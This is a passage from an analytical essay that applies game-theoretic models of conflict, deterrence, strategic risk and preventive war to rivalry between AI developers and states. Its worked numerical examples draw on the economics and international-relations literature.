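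*h* depends on how quickly the victim regains the power to punish, which may have little to do with AI. For a nuclear-armed state, *h* is close to 1 even if its AI program would take ten years to rebuild. If a court or an ally would punish A on the victim's behalf, *h* is the chance in each round that one of them does so. Companies that share a legal system therefore have some protection that two states lack.

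Faster reactions help less here than in a repeated game. Suppose A values next year's payoff at 80 percent of this year's. If B can respond every month instead of every year, A's δ per round rises from 0.8 to about 0.98, which makes restraint much easier to sustain in the ordinary game. But a ruined data center still takes as long to rebuild, so *h* falls as the rounds get shorter. With very short rounds, restraint depends on whether B recovers faster than A discounts the future, which here means an average recovery time below about four and a half years. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, study this kind of limit, in which the rounds shrink while the players' impatience and the rate at which the state changes stay fixed. This limit seems to better describe developers that can react within hours but need years to rebuild.

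So far *h* has been fixed, but a victorious developer might be able to lower it by attacking again whenever its rival starts to recover. Suppose A can keep B disabled by giving up *k* in every round after the first. A then gets 10 once and 10 − *k* in each later round. Peace is at least as good for A only if δ*k* ≥ 4, which means that at δ = 0.8, *k* must be at least 5, half of the 10 A would otherwise get each round. A decisive strategic advantage would probably make *k* small.

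### The same conflict as an exit game

Economists often model conflict as an exit game, which is simpler than a full stochastic game. In each round, two players choose whether to stay peaceful or attack. If both stay peaceful, they collect the benefits of peace and play another round. The first attack ends the game, and each player gets a fixed payoff that depends on who attacked. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) uses a game of this kind to study war between two armed groups.

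Chassang and Padro i Miquel remark that a repeated game with trigger strategies translates naturally into an exit game, even though nobody responds to an attack in an exit game. The modeller adds up everything the players would get from fighting each other forever and uses the total as the payoff for exit. The fighting continues after the exit, but the players make no further decisions that need modelling.

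The table shows this translation for the example above at δ = 0.8, where permanent peace is worth 30. All payoffs are totals starting from the round of the attack.

| | Rival recovers at once | Rival recovers with chance 0.2 a round | Rival never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a peaceful rival | 18 | 32.2 | 50 |
| Being attacked while peaceful | 8 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Both attacking | 10 | 10 | 10 |

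The exit game has the same rules in every column, so the two frameworks overlap. Calling a conflict an exit game therefore doesn't settle whether cooperation can last. If each player knows the other's payoffs, peace is an equilibrium whenever neither player's payoff from attacking a peaceful rival exceeds 30. The payoff from being attacked doesn't affect this condition, but it matters once the players can't be sure that the other side will stay peaceful.

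### When patience makes an attack more attractive

In the example with recovery, extra patience helps peace, except when *h* is 0, where it makes no difference. That changes if an attack is expensive and a successful one disables the rival for good.

Suppose an attack costs A a single payment *c* and disables B forever with probability *q*. A then gets 10 a round. If the attack fails, the two are hostile forever and A gets 2 a round. Averaged over all rounds, with later ones discounted, the attack is worth 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) − (1 − δ)*c*, so peace holds if

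6 ≥ 2 + 8*q* − (1 − δ)*c*.

With *c* = 10 and *q* = 0.6, A attacks once δ rises above 0.92. At δ = 0.9, peace is worth 60 in total and the attack is worth 68 − 10 = 58, so A stays peaceful. At δ = 0.99, peace is worth 600 and the attack is worth 680 − 10 = 670, so A attacks.

The cost is the same in both cases, but a patient developer weighs it against a much longer future. To deter A, an attack would have to cost at least 8 at δ = 0.9 and at least 80 at δ = 0.99. As δ approaches 1, any fixed cost eventually becomes too small to deter A. This holds only if the attack is worth more than peace before its cost is counted, which in this example requires a chance of success above one half. With a lower chance, A stays peaceful at every δ.

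Lasting damage, unlike a one-off cost, lowers the payoff in every later round. Suppose the attack destroys enough that A gets only 7 a round even if it wins. The average payoff from attacking is then 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5 a round before any one-off cost. This is less than the 6 from peace, so both patient and impatient developers prefer peace. A patient developer will therefore accept losing some data centers in a short fight, but may hold back if the attack would permanently reduce the value of winning.

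Economists found this effect of patience long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) use a model of conflict over time to show that rivals who value the future more can waste more on fighting each other. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023) write in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* that the model has two periods and gives the rivals a chance to eliminate each other. Winning the first period therefore brings more than that period's spoils.

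Skaperdas and Syropoulos list four things that make the outcome more inefficient: a higher value placed on the future, faster potential growth in resources, larger initial resources, and more effective means of conflict. All four have the same effect in the example above. Before any change, peace is worth 60 and an attack 58 (δ = 0.9, *c* = 10, *q* = 0.6), and each change in the table is enough on its own to make A attack.

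| Cause of greater waste in Skaperdas and Syropoulos | Change to the example | Peace | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals value the future more | δ rises to 0.99 | 600 | 670 |
| Resources can grow faster | All payoffs grow by 5 percent a round | 109 | 114 |
| Rivals start with more | All payoffs double | 120 | 126 |
| Conflict is more effective | *q* rises to 0.65 | 60 | 62 |

Growth and wealth matter because they raise the value of winning while the cost of attacking stays at 10. The example agrees with Skaperdas and Syropoulos only on the direction of these effects, because they measure how much is wasted, while the example shows whether peace holds. The effect of growth is still a concern for AI, because developers that expect the technology to become far more valuable have more reason to fight for control of it now, if control would last.

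A two-period model leaves little room for the threats that sustain cooperation in long games. The harmful effect of patience may not persist in a game with no known end, where the folk theorem might imply that cooperation can be sustained.

### Where the folk theorem stops

*A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) shows that if players are patient enough and can see each other's actions, they can sustain the same range of outcomes in a stochastic game as in Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem for repeated games. Those outcomes include mutual restraint.

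Renault and Ziliotto summarise the conditions the proof needs. The long-run average payoffs available must be the same whichever state the game starts in, and so must the lowest average that a player's opponents can force on it. The available payoffs must also vary enough for players' rewards to differ.

Permanently disabling a rival changes which payoffs are possible for the rest of the game. While both developers are active, B can hold A to an average of 2 by attacking in every round. Once A disables B, A gets 10, B can do nothing to reduce it, and the payoffs that were possible at the start, such as 6 for each, are no longer available. Punishment in a repeated game works by moving the players from a good equilibrium to a bad one, but A's attack has removed the bad one.

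Any positive recovery rate changes this. Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2009) note in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* that the starting state loses its influence if there is some state the game can reach from every other state, whatever the players' strategies. When *h* is above 0, "both developers are active" is such a state. Suppose *h* is 0.05 and B has just been disabled. A's average payoff from then on is about 7.5 at δ = 0.9, 3.3 at δ = 0.99 and 2.2 at δ = 0.999. The more patient A is, the less its victory is worth on average, because more of the payoff it cares about comes after B recovers.

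Hörner and colleagues also extend Dutta's theorem to players who can't see each other's actions directly but can tell from public signals, or from the change of state, who is likely to have deviated. This helps a little with sabotage, since a developer doesn't have to see its rival's hackers at work if it can see the damage. But a crippled training run can support a threat of punishment only if it points to one suspect more than to another or to an accident.

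The theorem allows large and even lasting changes in the players' positions, provided that nobody can make them irreversible. Fudenberg and Yamamoto cite a model in which firms gain know-how when they make sales and lose it through "organizational forgetting". A firm in that industry can lead for a long time and still lose its lead. If leads in AI behave like this, a repeated-game argument can hold even when developers are quite unequal.

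Irreversible moves can also make the effect of patience erratic. Renault and Ziliotto construct a game in which each of two players can leave early with a guaranteed average payoff of one half, while staying gives them at most 1 to share. Both will stay only if they can split it exactly evenly. To do that, one player must take everything for *N* rounds, after which an irreversible switch gives everything to the other forever. This split is even only when the discount factor δ satisfies δ*ᴺ* = 1/2. An even split is therefore possible at δ = 0.5, about 0.71 and about 0.79, but not at values in between, and the set of equilibria keeps changing as δ approaches 1. The game is artificial, and certain devices for coordinating the players' moves would remove the effect. But it shows that when some moves are irreversible, there may be no threshold above which players are always patient enough to cooperate.

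### Permanent and temporary elimination in a long rivalry

Caro-Burnett and colleagues study elimination in a game with no final round, a case that a two-period model can't test. Two states dispute a resource in every period. Each decides how much to arm, and then they either divide the resource or fight over it. Fighting destroys part of the resource, and a state's chance of winning equals its share of all the weapons. In some periods, the winner of a fight can also eliminate the loser by giving up a fixed amount of its payoff. These periods arrive at random, but both sides can see them coming.

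In the model, diplomacy always finds the best possible equilibrium. This assumption is optimistic, and it means that if peace fails, the cause is the states' incentives rather than misunderstanding.

Without elimination, the model behaves like other repeated games. Even if fighting destroys nothing, the two states can live in peace without weapons as long as δ is at least two thirds. But if elimination is permanent, lasting peace becomes impossible as δ approaches 1.

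Suppose a resource is worth 10 a period and a fight destroys a fifth of that period's resource. Two unarmed states at peace get 5 each per period. If elimination is possible, a state that acquires a few weapons will certainly defeat an unarmed rival. It then gets 8 minus the cost of elimination in that period, and 10 in every later one. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, attacking is worth 98 minus the cost of elimination and peace is worth 50, so unarmed peace is safe only if elimination costs at least 48. At δ = 0.99, elimination would have to cost at least 498, about fifty times what the resource yields in a period. If it costs somewhat less than this, the states may still keep the peace by arming, but very patient states end up fighting however much elimination costs.

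The states can still cooperate in periods when elimination isn't possible, because a fight would then hurt them without settling anything. They go to war as soon as elimination becomes possible, and the winner keeps the resource in peace forever. To an observer, the years before that war would look like cooperation in a repeated game. So a long record of restraint between AI developers wouldn't show that the restraint would survive the first real opportunity to eliminate a rival.

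Caro-Burnett and colleagues use γ for the chance that an eliminated state returns in each period, which plays the same role as *h* above. For any γ greater than 0, sufficiently patient states can again live in peace without weapons. When fighting destroys relatively little, a higher γ also makes open conflict less likely. Less patient states may cycle through cooperation, fighting, and renewed cooperation after the loser returns.

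These results agree with the folk theorem, but they apply to arbitrarily patient states, and real developers have some particular degree of patience. Adding a tiny recovery rate to the earlier example of an expensive attack (*c* = 10, *q* = 0.6) shows how much the degree of patience can matter. The table gives the average payoff per round from attacking. Peace gives 6 per round, so peace holds wherever the figure in the table is below 6.

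| δ | A disabled rival never recovers | It recovers with chance 0.001 a round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.80 | 5.76 |
| 0.99 | 6.70 | 6.27 |
| 0.999 | 6.79 | 4.39 |

With a one-in-a-thousand chance of recovery each round, peace holds at δ = 0.9, fails at 0.99 and holds again at 0.999. If a round is a year, such a slow recovery would deter only a developer that cares about events a thousand years away. For a less patient developer, the rival is effectively gone for good. In practice, then, whether a rival can recover matters less than whether it would recover soon enough for the attacker to care.

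### Which attacks can a repeated game represent?

Most hostile moves AI developers could make, such as stealing model weights or crashing a training run, leave the victim able to retaliate eventually. A repeated game represents these moves well enough if the threshold for δ is raised to account for slower recovery, but it can't represent a move that removes the other player. Applying the folk theorem without that move ignores the main reason to doubt that cooperation would last.

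The historical record suggests that states rarely eliminate each other completely and permanently. Caro-Burnett and colleagues cite defeated powers that came back, such as Napoleon, who returned from exile on Elba within a year, and Iraq, which spent a decade rebuilding after the 1991 Gulf War. Their near-permanent case is the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, after which Japan's ability to project military power was effectively curtailed. Companies are easier to eliminate because a bankrupt firm's staff and computers soon go to other organizations. A state or company with a decisive strategic advantage could also permanently eliminate a state, because it could foresee and stop a recovery.

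Nobody can know in advance which kind of attack they are about to make, and this uncertainty is itself bad for peace. Suppose A can attack at no cost and is certain to disable B. With probability *p* the damage is permanent, and otherwise B is back in the next round and hostile forever. Peace then requires

δ(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.5.

If the chance of permanent damage is 20 percent, δ must be at least 0.625 to keep A from attacking. At 40 percent, it must be at least 0.83. At 50 percent or more, A attacks however patient it is. If B is instead certain to recover eventually, with a 50 percent chance in each round, a δ of 0.67 is enough to prevent an attack, even though B is still back after one round only half the time.

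## Can fear of being struck first cause an attack that neither side wants?

In the models discussed so far, a developer attacked only when it gained more from attacking than from peace. But two developers could both prefer peace and still attack, each because it expects the other to. If striking first is an advantage, a developer that thinks its rival is about to strike has a reason to strike before the rival does. The rival can see this, so it has a reason to strike even sooner.

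### Schelling's burglar

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear of being struck first could lead two rational players into an attack that neither wants. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). The chapter begins with a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot, and so on, and either might then fire in self-defense.

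Schelling found that if both players calculate and know the basic risks, a small suspicion on each side doesn't grow with every round of "he thinks I think". The original risk is either large enough to justify an attack by itself or has no effect on what the players choose. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a surprise attack 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known probability *p* of attacking irrationally or by mistake. Against such a rival, peace is worth (1 − *p*) − 0.5*p* and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − *p*), so peace is better as long as the rival's *p* is below 0.5. When *p* is 0.2 for both sides, neither chooses to attack, and each side's chance of attacking stays at 20 percent. If *p* is above 0.5 for either side, both attack for certain.

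Fear builds on itself if a frightened player becomes more likely to attack by mistake. Nerves can cause this, but Schelling shows that it can also happen to rational players who rely on imperfect warning systems. Such a system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A side that becomes more worried about a surprise attack will usually accept more false alarms. This makes it more likely to "retaliate" against a rival that did nothing, so the rival makes its own system more sensitive too.

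Both sides would be safer with less sensitive warning systems. If the two sides are alike, they would do best with no warning systems at all. But an agreement to reduce sensitivity would be hard to check, because sensitivity depends on how much evidence each side will demand in a crisis. AI developers face a similar choice, since a training run can fail because of sabotage or an ordinary bug. A developer that treats every unexplained failure as an attack will miss few real attacks, but it may strike an innocent rival.

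### How small differences in judgment can end a peace

Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that careful calculation can also lead to an attack if the two sides judge their situation slightly differently. They use the exit game from the previous section, in which the first attack ends the game. Each round of peace is worth *r* to each side, so permanent peace is worth *r*/(1 − δ). Three totals describe what a side gets once there is an attack:

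- *F* if it strikes first against a peaceful rival
- *W* if both strike at once
- *S* if it is peaceful and its rival strikes first

*F* is larger than *W*, which is larger than *S*, so each side has two possible reasons to attack. The predatory incentive, *F* − *r*/(1 − δ), is what a side gains by attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful. The preemptive incentive, *W* − *S*, is what it gains by attacking when the rival is also about to attack.

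As in the previous section, if both sides know all the payoffs, peace can last whatever *W* and *S* are, as long as

*F* ≤ *r*/(1 − δ).

Suppose *r* = 6, δ = 0.9, *F* = 50, *W* = 20 and *S* = 5. A developer then faces these totals:

| | Rival stays peaceful | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stays peaceful | 60 | 5 |
| Developer attacks | 50 | 20 |

This game is a stag hunt. Peace is an equilibrium because a developer whose rival stays peaceful gets 60 points by staying peaceful too and only 50 by attacking, a difference of 10. But if its rival attacks, it ends up 15 points worse off by staying peaceful than by attacking. It should therefore attack if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that its rival will.

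Now suppose the value of peace varies from round to round, and each developer has only its own very accurate but imperfect estimate of this round's value. A very bad round is possible, however unlikely. Peace from the next round onward is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 today, so a developer whose estimate for this round was below −4 would expect less than 50 from peace. It would attack even if it were sure its rival was peaceful.

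A developer with an estimate just above −4 would prefer peace if it could trust its rival. But the rival's estimate may be just below −4, in which case the rival will attack, so this developer attacks too. A developer with a slightly higher estimate then has the same worry, and the reasoning spreads upward from one estimate to the next. It stops at the estimate where peace is as good as attacking even if the rival is equally likely to do either. Peace therefore survives only if *r*/(1 − δ) + *S* is greater than *F* + *W*, or

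*r*/(1 − δ) > *F* + *W* − *S*.

In the example, *F* + *W* − *S* is 65, more than 60. The reasoning spreads up to an estimate of 11, well above the true value of 6, so both developers attack even though both know almost exactly what peace is worth. If *S* rises from 5 to 12, *F* + *W* − *S* falls to 58, the reasoning stops at an estimate of 4, and peace survives. The attacker's payoffs don't change, but the victim of a surprise attack does better, so each developer has less reason to attack out of fear.

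Chassang and Padro i Miquel call this problem strategic risk. It remains even when the players' estimates become almost perfect, so better intelligence doesn't remove it. It also matters little whether the players are unsure about the value of peace or the gains from attacking. Even when the stricter condition holds, peace is possible but not guaranteed, because mutual attack is always an equilibrium too.

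Few leaders would follow such a long chain of reasoning, which leads to the rule that peace should still be worth choosing if the rival has a 50% chance of attacking. But this rule fits the treatment in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey in which being cheated meant a large loss and few people cooperated.

Strategic risk also makes quick recovery more important. In the earlier example of a rival that may recover, with δ = 0.8, peace requires a recovery rate of at least 25 percent a round, or an average recovery time of at most four rounds. If *F*, *W* and *S* are calculated from the same payoffs, the stricter condition requires a rate of more than 37.5 percent, or an average recovery time of less than about 2.7 rounds.

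### More weapons, unequal weapons and outside help

The usual argument for deterrence is that more weapons make war worse and therefore less tempting. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that this always holds if both sides know the payoffs and arm equally, because *F* falls. Under strategic risk, it depends on whether *S* falls faster than *F*. The table continues the example with invented numbers. Peace survives if the number in the last column is below 60.

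| Weapons on both sides | *F* | *W* | *S* | *F* + *W* − *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 50 | 20 | 12 | 58 |
| Intermediate | 48 | 17 | 3 | 62 |
| Extremely destructive | −90 | −95 | −100 | −85 |

Intermediate weapons slightly reduce the gain from striking first but greatly increase the harm to a side caught off guard. With extremely destructive weapons, both sides are ruined no matter who strikes first, so neither greed nor fear is a reason to attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the Cold War from becoming a direct war, while semi-automatic guns fuel civil wars in Africa. They built the model with this contrast in mind, so it isn't an independent test of the model. The result for intermediate weapons also requires that, at some level of armament, a few more weapons make a surprise attack much more damaging.

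Unequal strength always makes peace harder if both sides know the payoffs, because the stronger side gains more from attacking. Under strategic risk, it can help. For sides A and B with different payoffs, peace has to be worth more to each than striking first, and the condition becomes

(*P* − *F*ₐ)(*P* − *F*ᵦ) > (*W*ₐ − *S*ₐ)(*W*ᵦ − *S*ᵦ),

where *P* is the value of permanent peace. If both sides have the original payoffs of 50, 20 and 5, the left side is 10 × 10 = 100 and the right side is 15 × 15 = 225, so peace fails. Now suppose A is much stronger, with payoffs of 56, 52 and 48, and B gets 10, 4 and 2. The left side is 4 × 50 = 200 and the right side is 4 × 2 = 8, so peace survives. A would win even if B struck first, and B would lose even if it struck at the same time as A, so neither gains much by preempting the other.

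Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that policies to equalize the strength of two hostile groups may be misguided. But the weaker side must be able to make an attack unprofitable. If A's payoff from striking first rose from 56 to 61, A would attack whether or not it feared an attack from B.

The prospect of outside intervention also has two opposing effects. If peacekeepers would arrive only after some fighting, they would shorten the punishment that an aggressor expects, so with known payoffs it would be better for them to promise never to come. But they would also limit the victim's losses, which reduces fear. Suppose a settlement would give each side 4 a round. In a given round without one, the side that struck first would get 3 and its victim 0, while each side would get 2 if both had struck at once. Since 3 + 2 − 0 is more than 4, bringing the settlement forward to that round makes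 peace easier to sustain. If the victim had recovered enough to get 2, an earlier settlement would make peace harder to sustain, since 3 + 2 − 2 is less than 4. Late intervention therefore helps most in conflicts where the victim falls further behind over time, as one might expect after a crippling attack on an AI developer.

### Mutual fear or a game of chicken?

A first-strike advantage doesn't always make players afraid of each other. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), two players each control part of a disputed territory. Each can accept the current division or make an irrevocable claim to more. If only one makes a claim, the other can give way or fight. If both make claims, they fight. Neither knows exactly how much the other would lose by making a claim.

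Under mutual fear, a player is more likely to make a claim if it expects its rival to make one. The alternative is a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A player in this game is less likely to make a claim if it expects its rival to make one, because it wants to avoid a collision. Players in this game are aggressive because each expects the other to back down.

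Baliga and Sjöström find that mutual fear arises only when fighting lowers payoffs a little and moving first gives a large advantage. For example, suppose two equal players each start with half the territory and value any share at its square root, so all of it is worth 1 and half is worth about 0.71. If fighting lowers a player's payoff by more than about 0.21, the game is always chicken. If fighting lowers it by 0.1, the game becomes one of mutual fear only when moving first raises a player's chance of winning from 50 percent to more than about 79 percent.

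The advantage has to be this large because it increases both the loss from staying passive against an aggressive rival and the gain from making a claim against a passive one. Fear can be the stronger motive only because Baliga and Sjöström assume that players care more about keeping what they have than about gaining the same amount. If players are willing to gamble because the prize is hard to divide, the game is chicken. A race for control over superintelligence might be like this, though not for a state that mainly wants to survive.

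In this model, a player that makes no claim can always avoid a fight by conceding. That fits open ultimatums, such as the threats in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. It doesn't fit sabotage without warning. Baliga and Sjöström note that if players feared surprise attacks that led automatically to war, mutual fear could exist even when fighting would be very damaging. Covert sabotage therefore seems closer to Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model.

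Reassurance can reduce the danger when developers fear each other, but in a game of chicken, looking weak encourages rivals to challenge a developer.

### Security, backups and large leads

These models are about armed groups and territory, so applying them to AI developers takes some judgment. The table shows how changes to developer A would likely affect its own payoffs and those of its rival, B.

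| Change to A | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening: better protection against hackers and physical attack | *S* rises, but so do *W* and *F* if B's retaliation does less damage | *F* falls |
| Backups: spare computers and protected copies of its models | *S* rises most if A can recover quickly; *W* and *F* may rise too | *F* falls because the damage doesn't last |
| A large but not decisive lead | *F* rises; *W* − *S* shrinks if A would win anyway | *F* falls; *W* − *S* shrinks if B would lose anyway |
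| A decisive strategic advantage | *F* may exceed the value of peace | B can do little to deter A |

Raising *S* alone made peace robust in the example, but real defenses rarely do only that. Chassang and Padro i Miquel examine missile defenses and bunkers in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (2008). These make a country safer from attack, but also safer from retaliation if it is the aggressor. With known payoffs, they make peace harder to sustain. Under strategic risk, they could help or harm peace, but they tend to harm it if the players are patient. This is because who struck first matters only in the first round of fighting, so a defense reduces the incentive to preempt only in that round, while it protects an aggressor in all the later ones.

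Suppose both developers build backups, and *S* rises from 5 to 12. Of those 7 points, 4 come from doing better in the later rounds of a conflict, so *W* also rises by 4, to 24. *F* rises by only 2, to 52, because a rival with backups is a less rewarding target. *F* + *W* − *S* is then 64, only 1 below the original 65 and still too high for peace to last. Backups would do more for peace if retaliation came from a court, an ally or an army, because copies of a model don't protect an aggressor against any of these.

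Helping only the victim of a first strike avoids the problem. Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that under strategic risk, a country makes peace easier to sustain by joining an alliance that defends it only against unprovoked attacks. An equivalent for AI might be a promise by cloud companies or friendly governments to lend computing power to any developer that a rival sabotages. The promise works only if outsiders can tell who attacked first, which may be difficult after a cyberattack. If they can't, it also helps aggressors and has the same drawbacks as a missile defense.

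A developer may benefit from making its rival more secure. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy one for them, because otherwise they can't do business. He argues that a country may likewise gain by paying to improve its enemy's alert system, or by visibly limiting its own ability to launch a surprise attack, because an enemy that is hard to surprise has less reason to strike out of fear.

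A large lead could make two developers less afraid of each other, as long as the laggard could still deter the leader from attacking. Cyberweapons that depend on surprise would probably make both developers more afraid. Like the intermediate weapons above, such weapons could badly hurt an unprepared victim while leaving the attacker unharmed.

Nobody has measured *F*, *W* or *S* for any pair of AI developers. In the example, a difference of 7 points in *S* determines whether peace survives. An outsider could easily misjudge a payoff by more than that, and so could the developers, who will act on what they believe. Baliga and Sjöström point out that people in Germany and Britain before the First World War believed the attacker had the advantage, when trench warfare favored the defender.

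## Why might a developer attack before its rival pulls ahead?

A developer can also have a reason to attack a rival that is growing stronger, even if that rival has no plans to attack anyone. In a preventive attack, one side fights now because it expects to be in a worse position later. It worries more about the peace terms its rival will be able to demand than about a future war.

### A promise the rising side won't keep

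War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there is always some division of the undamaged whole that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to agree on one. They may misjudge each other's strength or resolve. But Fearon showed that they can also fail when neither is mistaken, because of a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

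Suppose one side is rising and the other declining. While the declining side is still strong, the rising side would like to avoid a fight by promising it a generous share for years to come. But no court or government above them can enforce that promise, and once the rising side is stronger, it can demand more and the declining side will have to accept. The declining side can foresee this, so it may fight while its chances are still good.

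In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Robert Powell (2004) found the same problem outside international politics, in models of coups, civil wars and legislation. In the civil war model, a temporarily weak government offers rebels control of their region. The rebels expect the government to take that control back when it recovers, so they fight while it is weak.

Powell also proved a general result for stochastic games. He measures a player's power by the payoff it can secure whatever the others do. If every peaceful course of events includes a round in which one player's power grows by more than the total that peace would save, then every equilibrium involves some wasteful conflict. Threats of later punishment sustain cooperation in a repeated game, but they can't prevent conflict under this condition.

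### How large a shift is too large?

An example shows where the limit lies. Two sides divide a prize worth 1 in each round. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize forever. The rising side wins with probability *p* if they fight now and *p*′ if they fight in any later round. War does one-time damage worth *c* to the declining side and, for simplicity, none to the rising side. Let the discount factor δ = 0.9, *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 3. The whole prize is then worth 10 over time, and attacking now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4 to the declining side.

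If the declining side waits, the most it can get in this round is the entire prize, worth 1. Suppose the rising side makes every offer from the next round on. It will then offer only enough to prevent a war, so the declining side will get exactly what a war would bring it at that point. It therefore attacks now if

(1 − *p*)/(1 − δ) − *c* > 1 + δ[(1 − *p*′)/(1 − δ) − *c*],

which simplifies to

δ*p*′ − *p* > (1 − δ)²*c*.

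The right side of the inequality is 0.03. If the rising side's chance of winning grows to 0.35, the left side is 0.015 and waiting is worth up to 4.15 to the declining side, so peace holds. If the chance grows to 0.6, the left side is 0.24 and waiting is worth at most 1.9, so the declining side attacks.

That war leaves the declining side with 4 and the rising side with 3, out of a possible 10. An even split forever would give each side 5, but the rising side can't credibly promise that, because from the next round on it could cut the declining side's share to a total of 1 and still avoid a war.

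The result depends on who makes the later offers. Powell returned to the problem two years later in *War as a Commitment Problem*, and the general condition there doesn't assume that the rising side does. Applied to this example, it says that peace is impossible only if

δ*p*′ − *p* > (1 − δ)*c*.

The right side of the condition is now 0.3, so a rise to 0.6 no longer makes war unavoidable. If the declining side still makes the offers after the shift, it has to give up only 6, which is what the rising side could win by fighting. It keeps 4 instead of 1, and waiting is worth up to 4.6. The table gives the value that *p*′ must exceed for war to follow in each case.

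| δ | If the rising side makes the later offers | If the declining side makes them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | No shift causes war | No shift causes war |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | Just over 0.30 | 0.33 |

A developer with overwhelming AI would probably dictate terms, so the lower thresholds are more relevant. In both cases, patience makes war more likely, as in the earlier example of an expensive attack.

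Lasting damage is again a stronger deterrent. In Powell's own example of preventive war, fighting permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, and the declining side makes the offers. If both sides are very patient, war follows when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning. If war destroys 10 percent of the prize, this chance has to rise by more than about 11 percentage points. If war destroys 20 percent, it has to rise by more than 25 points, and if war destroys half, no shift is large enough.

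Whether a shift in power leads to war depends on its speed as well as its size. In the earlier example with *c* = 3, if the rising side makes the offers, a jump from 0.3 to 0.6 in one round causes a war, but the same rise in five equal steps of 0.06 doesn't. When the rise is gradual, the declining side loses so little by waiting each round that the rising side can compensate it out of that round's prize. If rounds are years, a rival that needs five years to build a large lead in AI is less likely to provoke an attack than one that needs a few months.

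Powell argues that a first-strike advantage can cause war in the same way as a shift in power over time. A side that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival. Suppose striking first raises a side's chance of winning by *f*, being struck first lowers it by *f*, and war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. No peaceful division satisfies both sides if 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*. When war destroys 20 percent of the prize, a gap of more than 25 points between striking first and striking second is enough to cause war, the same threshold as for a shift over time.

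Concessions can shift power too, if the two sides are bargaining over something that makes its owner stronger. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Each concession makes the next demand harder to resist, but Fearon found that there is no war as long as small concessions change the balance of power only slightly. War becomes possible when one more concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in power. Similarly, selling advanced chips to a rival could be safe if a few more chips make its AI only slightly better, but dangerous if they let it automate AI research.

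A state may also attack when power isn't shifting, because deterring its rival forever costs too much. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might eventually drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If so, he thought, the government would have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. In Powell's model, if striking first brings no advantage and both sides are very patient, at least one of them prefers war when fighting would destroy a smaller share of their resources than they spend on arms. The United States did not attack, so a president may take this argument seriously and still not act on it.

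### Why not stop the shift, or bargain over it?

In Powell's model of preventive war, power shifts without either side choosing it. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro object that most large, rapid shifts come from military programs that a state chooses to start. If the declining side can detect such a program in time, the threat of a preventive attack stops the rising side from starting it.

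In the example, if the rising side openly begins a program to raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6, it can expect a war, from which it gets 3 minus the cost of the program. Without the program, it can get as much as 6 in peace, so it has no reason to begin, and nobody fights. Debs and Monteiro conclude that uncertainty must be part of the cause of war. A state that thinks it can hide a program may be tempted to finish it before its rival finds out. Knowing this, the rival may attack without firm evidence of a program.

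Suppose the declining side has a deal that gives it 0.45 a round, worth 4.5 in total, and suspects that the rising side is secretly building up. Waiting is worth 4.5 if the suspicion is wrong, but only 0.45 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.35 if it is right. Attacking is worth 4 either way, so the declining side attacks once it thinks the chance of a secret buildup exceeds about 16 percent. If the deal gave it half the prize, that threshold would rise to about 28 percent. A rising side that is not secretly building up may therefore benefit from offering a more generous deal.

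Debs and Monteiro illustrate the argument with the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which was meant to stop weapons programs that turned out not to exist. They also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that aren't arming.

This argument fits a secret government AI project well, but it is less reassuring when the shift comes from commercial development. Much of the progress in AI comes from companies that train models to sell them, and a country would have to give up a good deal of that business to avoid alarming its rivals. The threat of an attack is less likely to deter growth that the rising side wants for other reasons.

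Thomas Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over Power*, asks why the rising side doesn't offer to limit its own future strength, as states sometimes do by creating demilitarized zones or abandoning weapons programs. He shows that shifts in power never cause war between fully informed states that can negotiate over the sources of their power. In the example, the rising side could agree to stop at 0.35, or to take five rounds to reach 0.6, and either deal would leave both sides better off than a war. Stafford and Trager studied a bargain of this kind between two AI powers, in which the leader shares knowledge to keep its lead constant.

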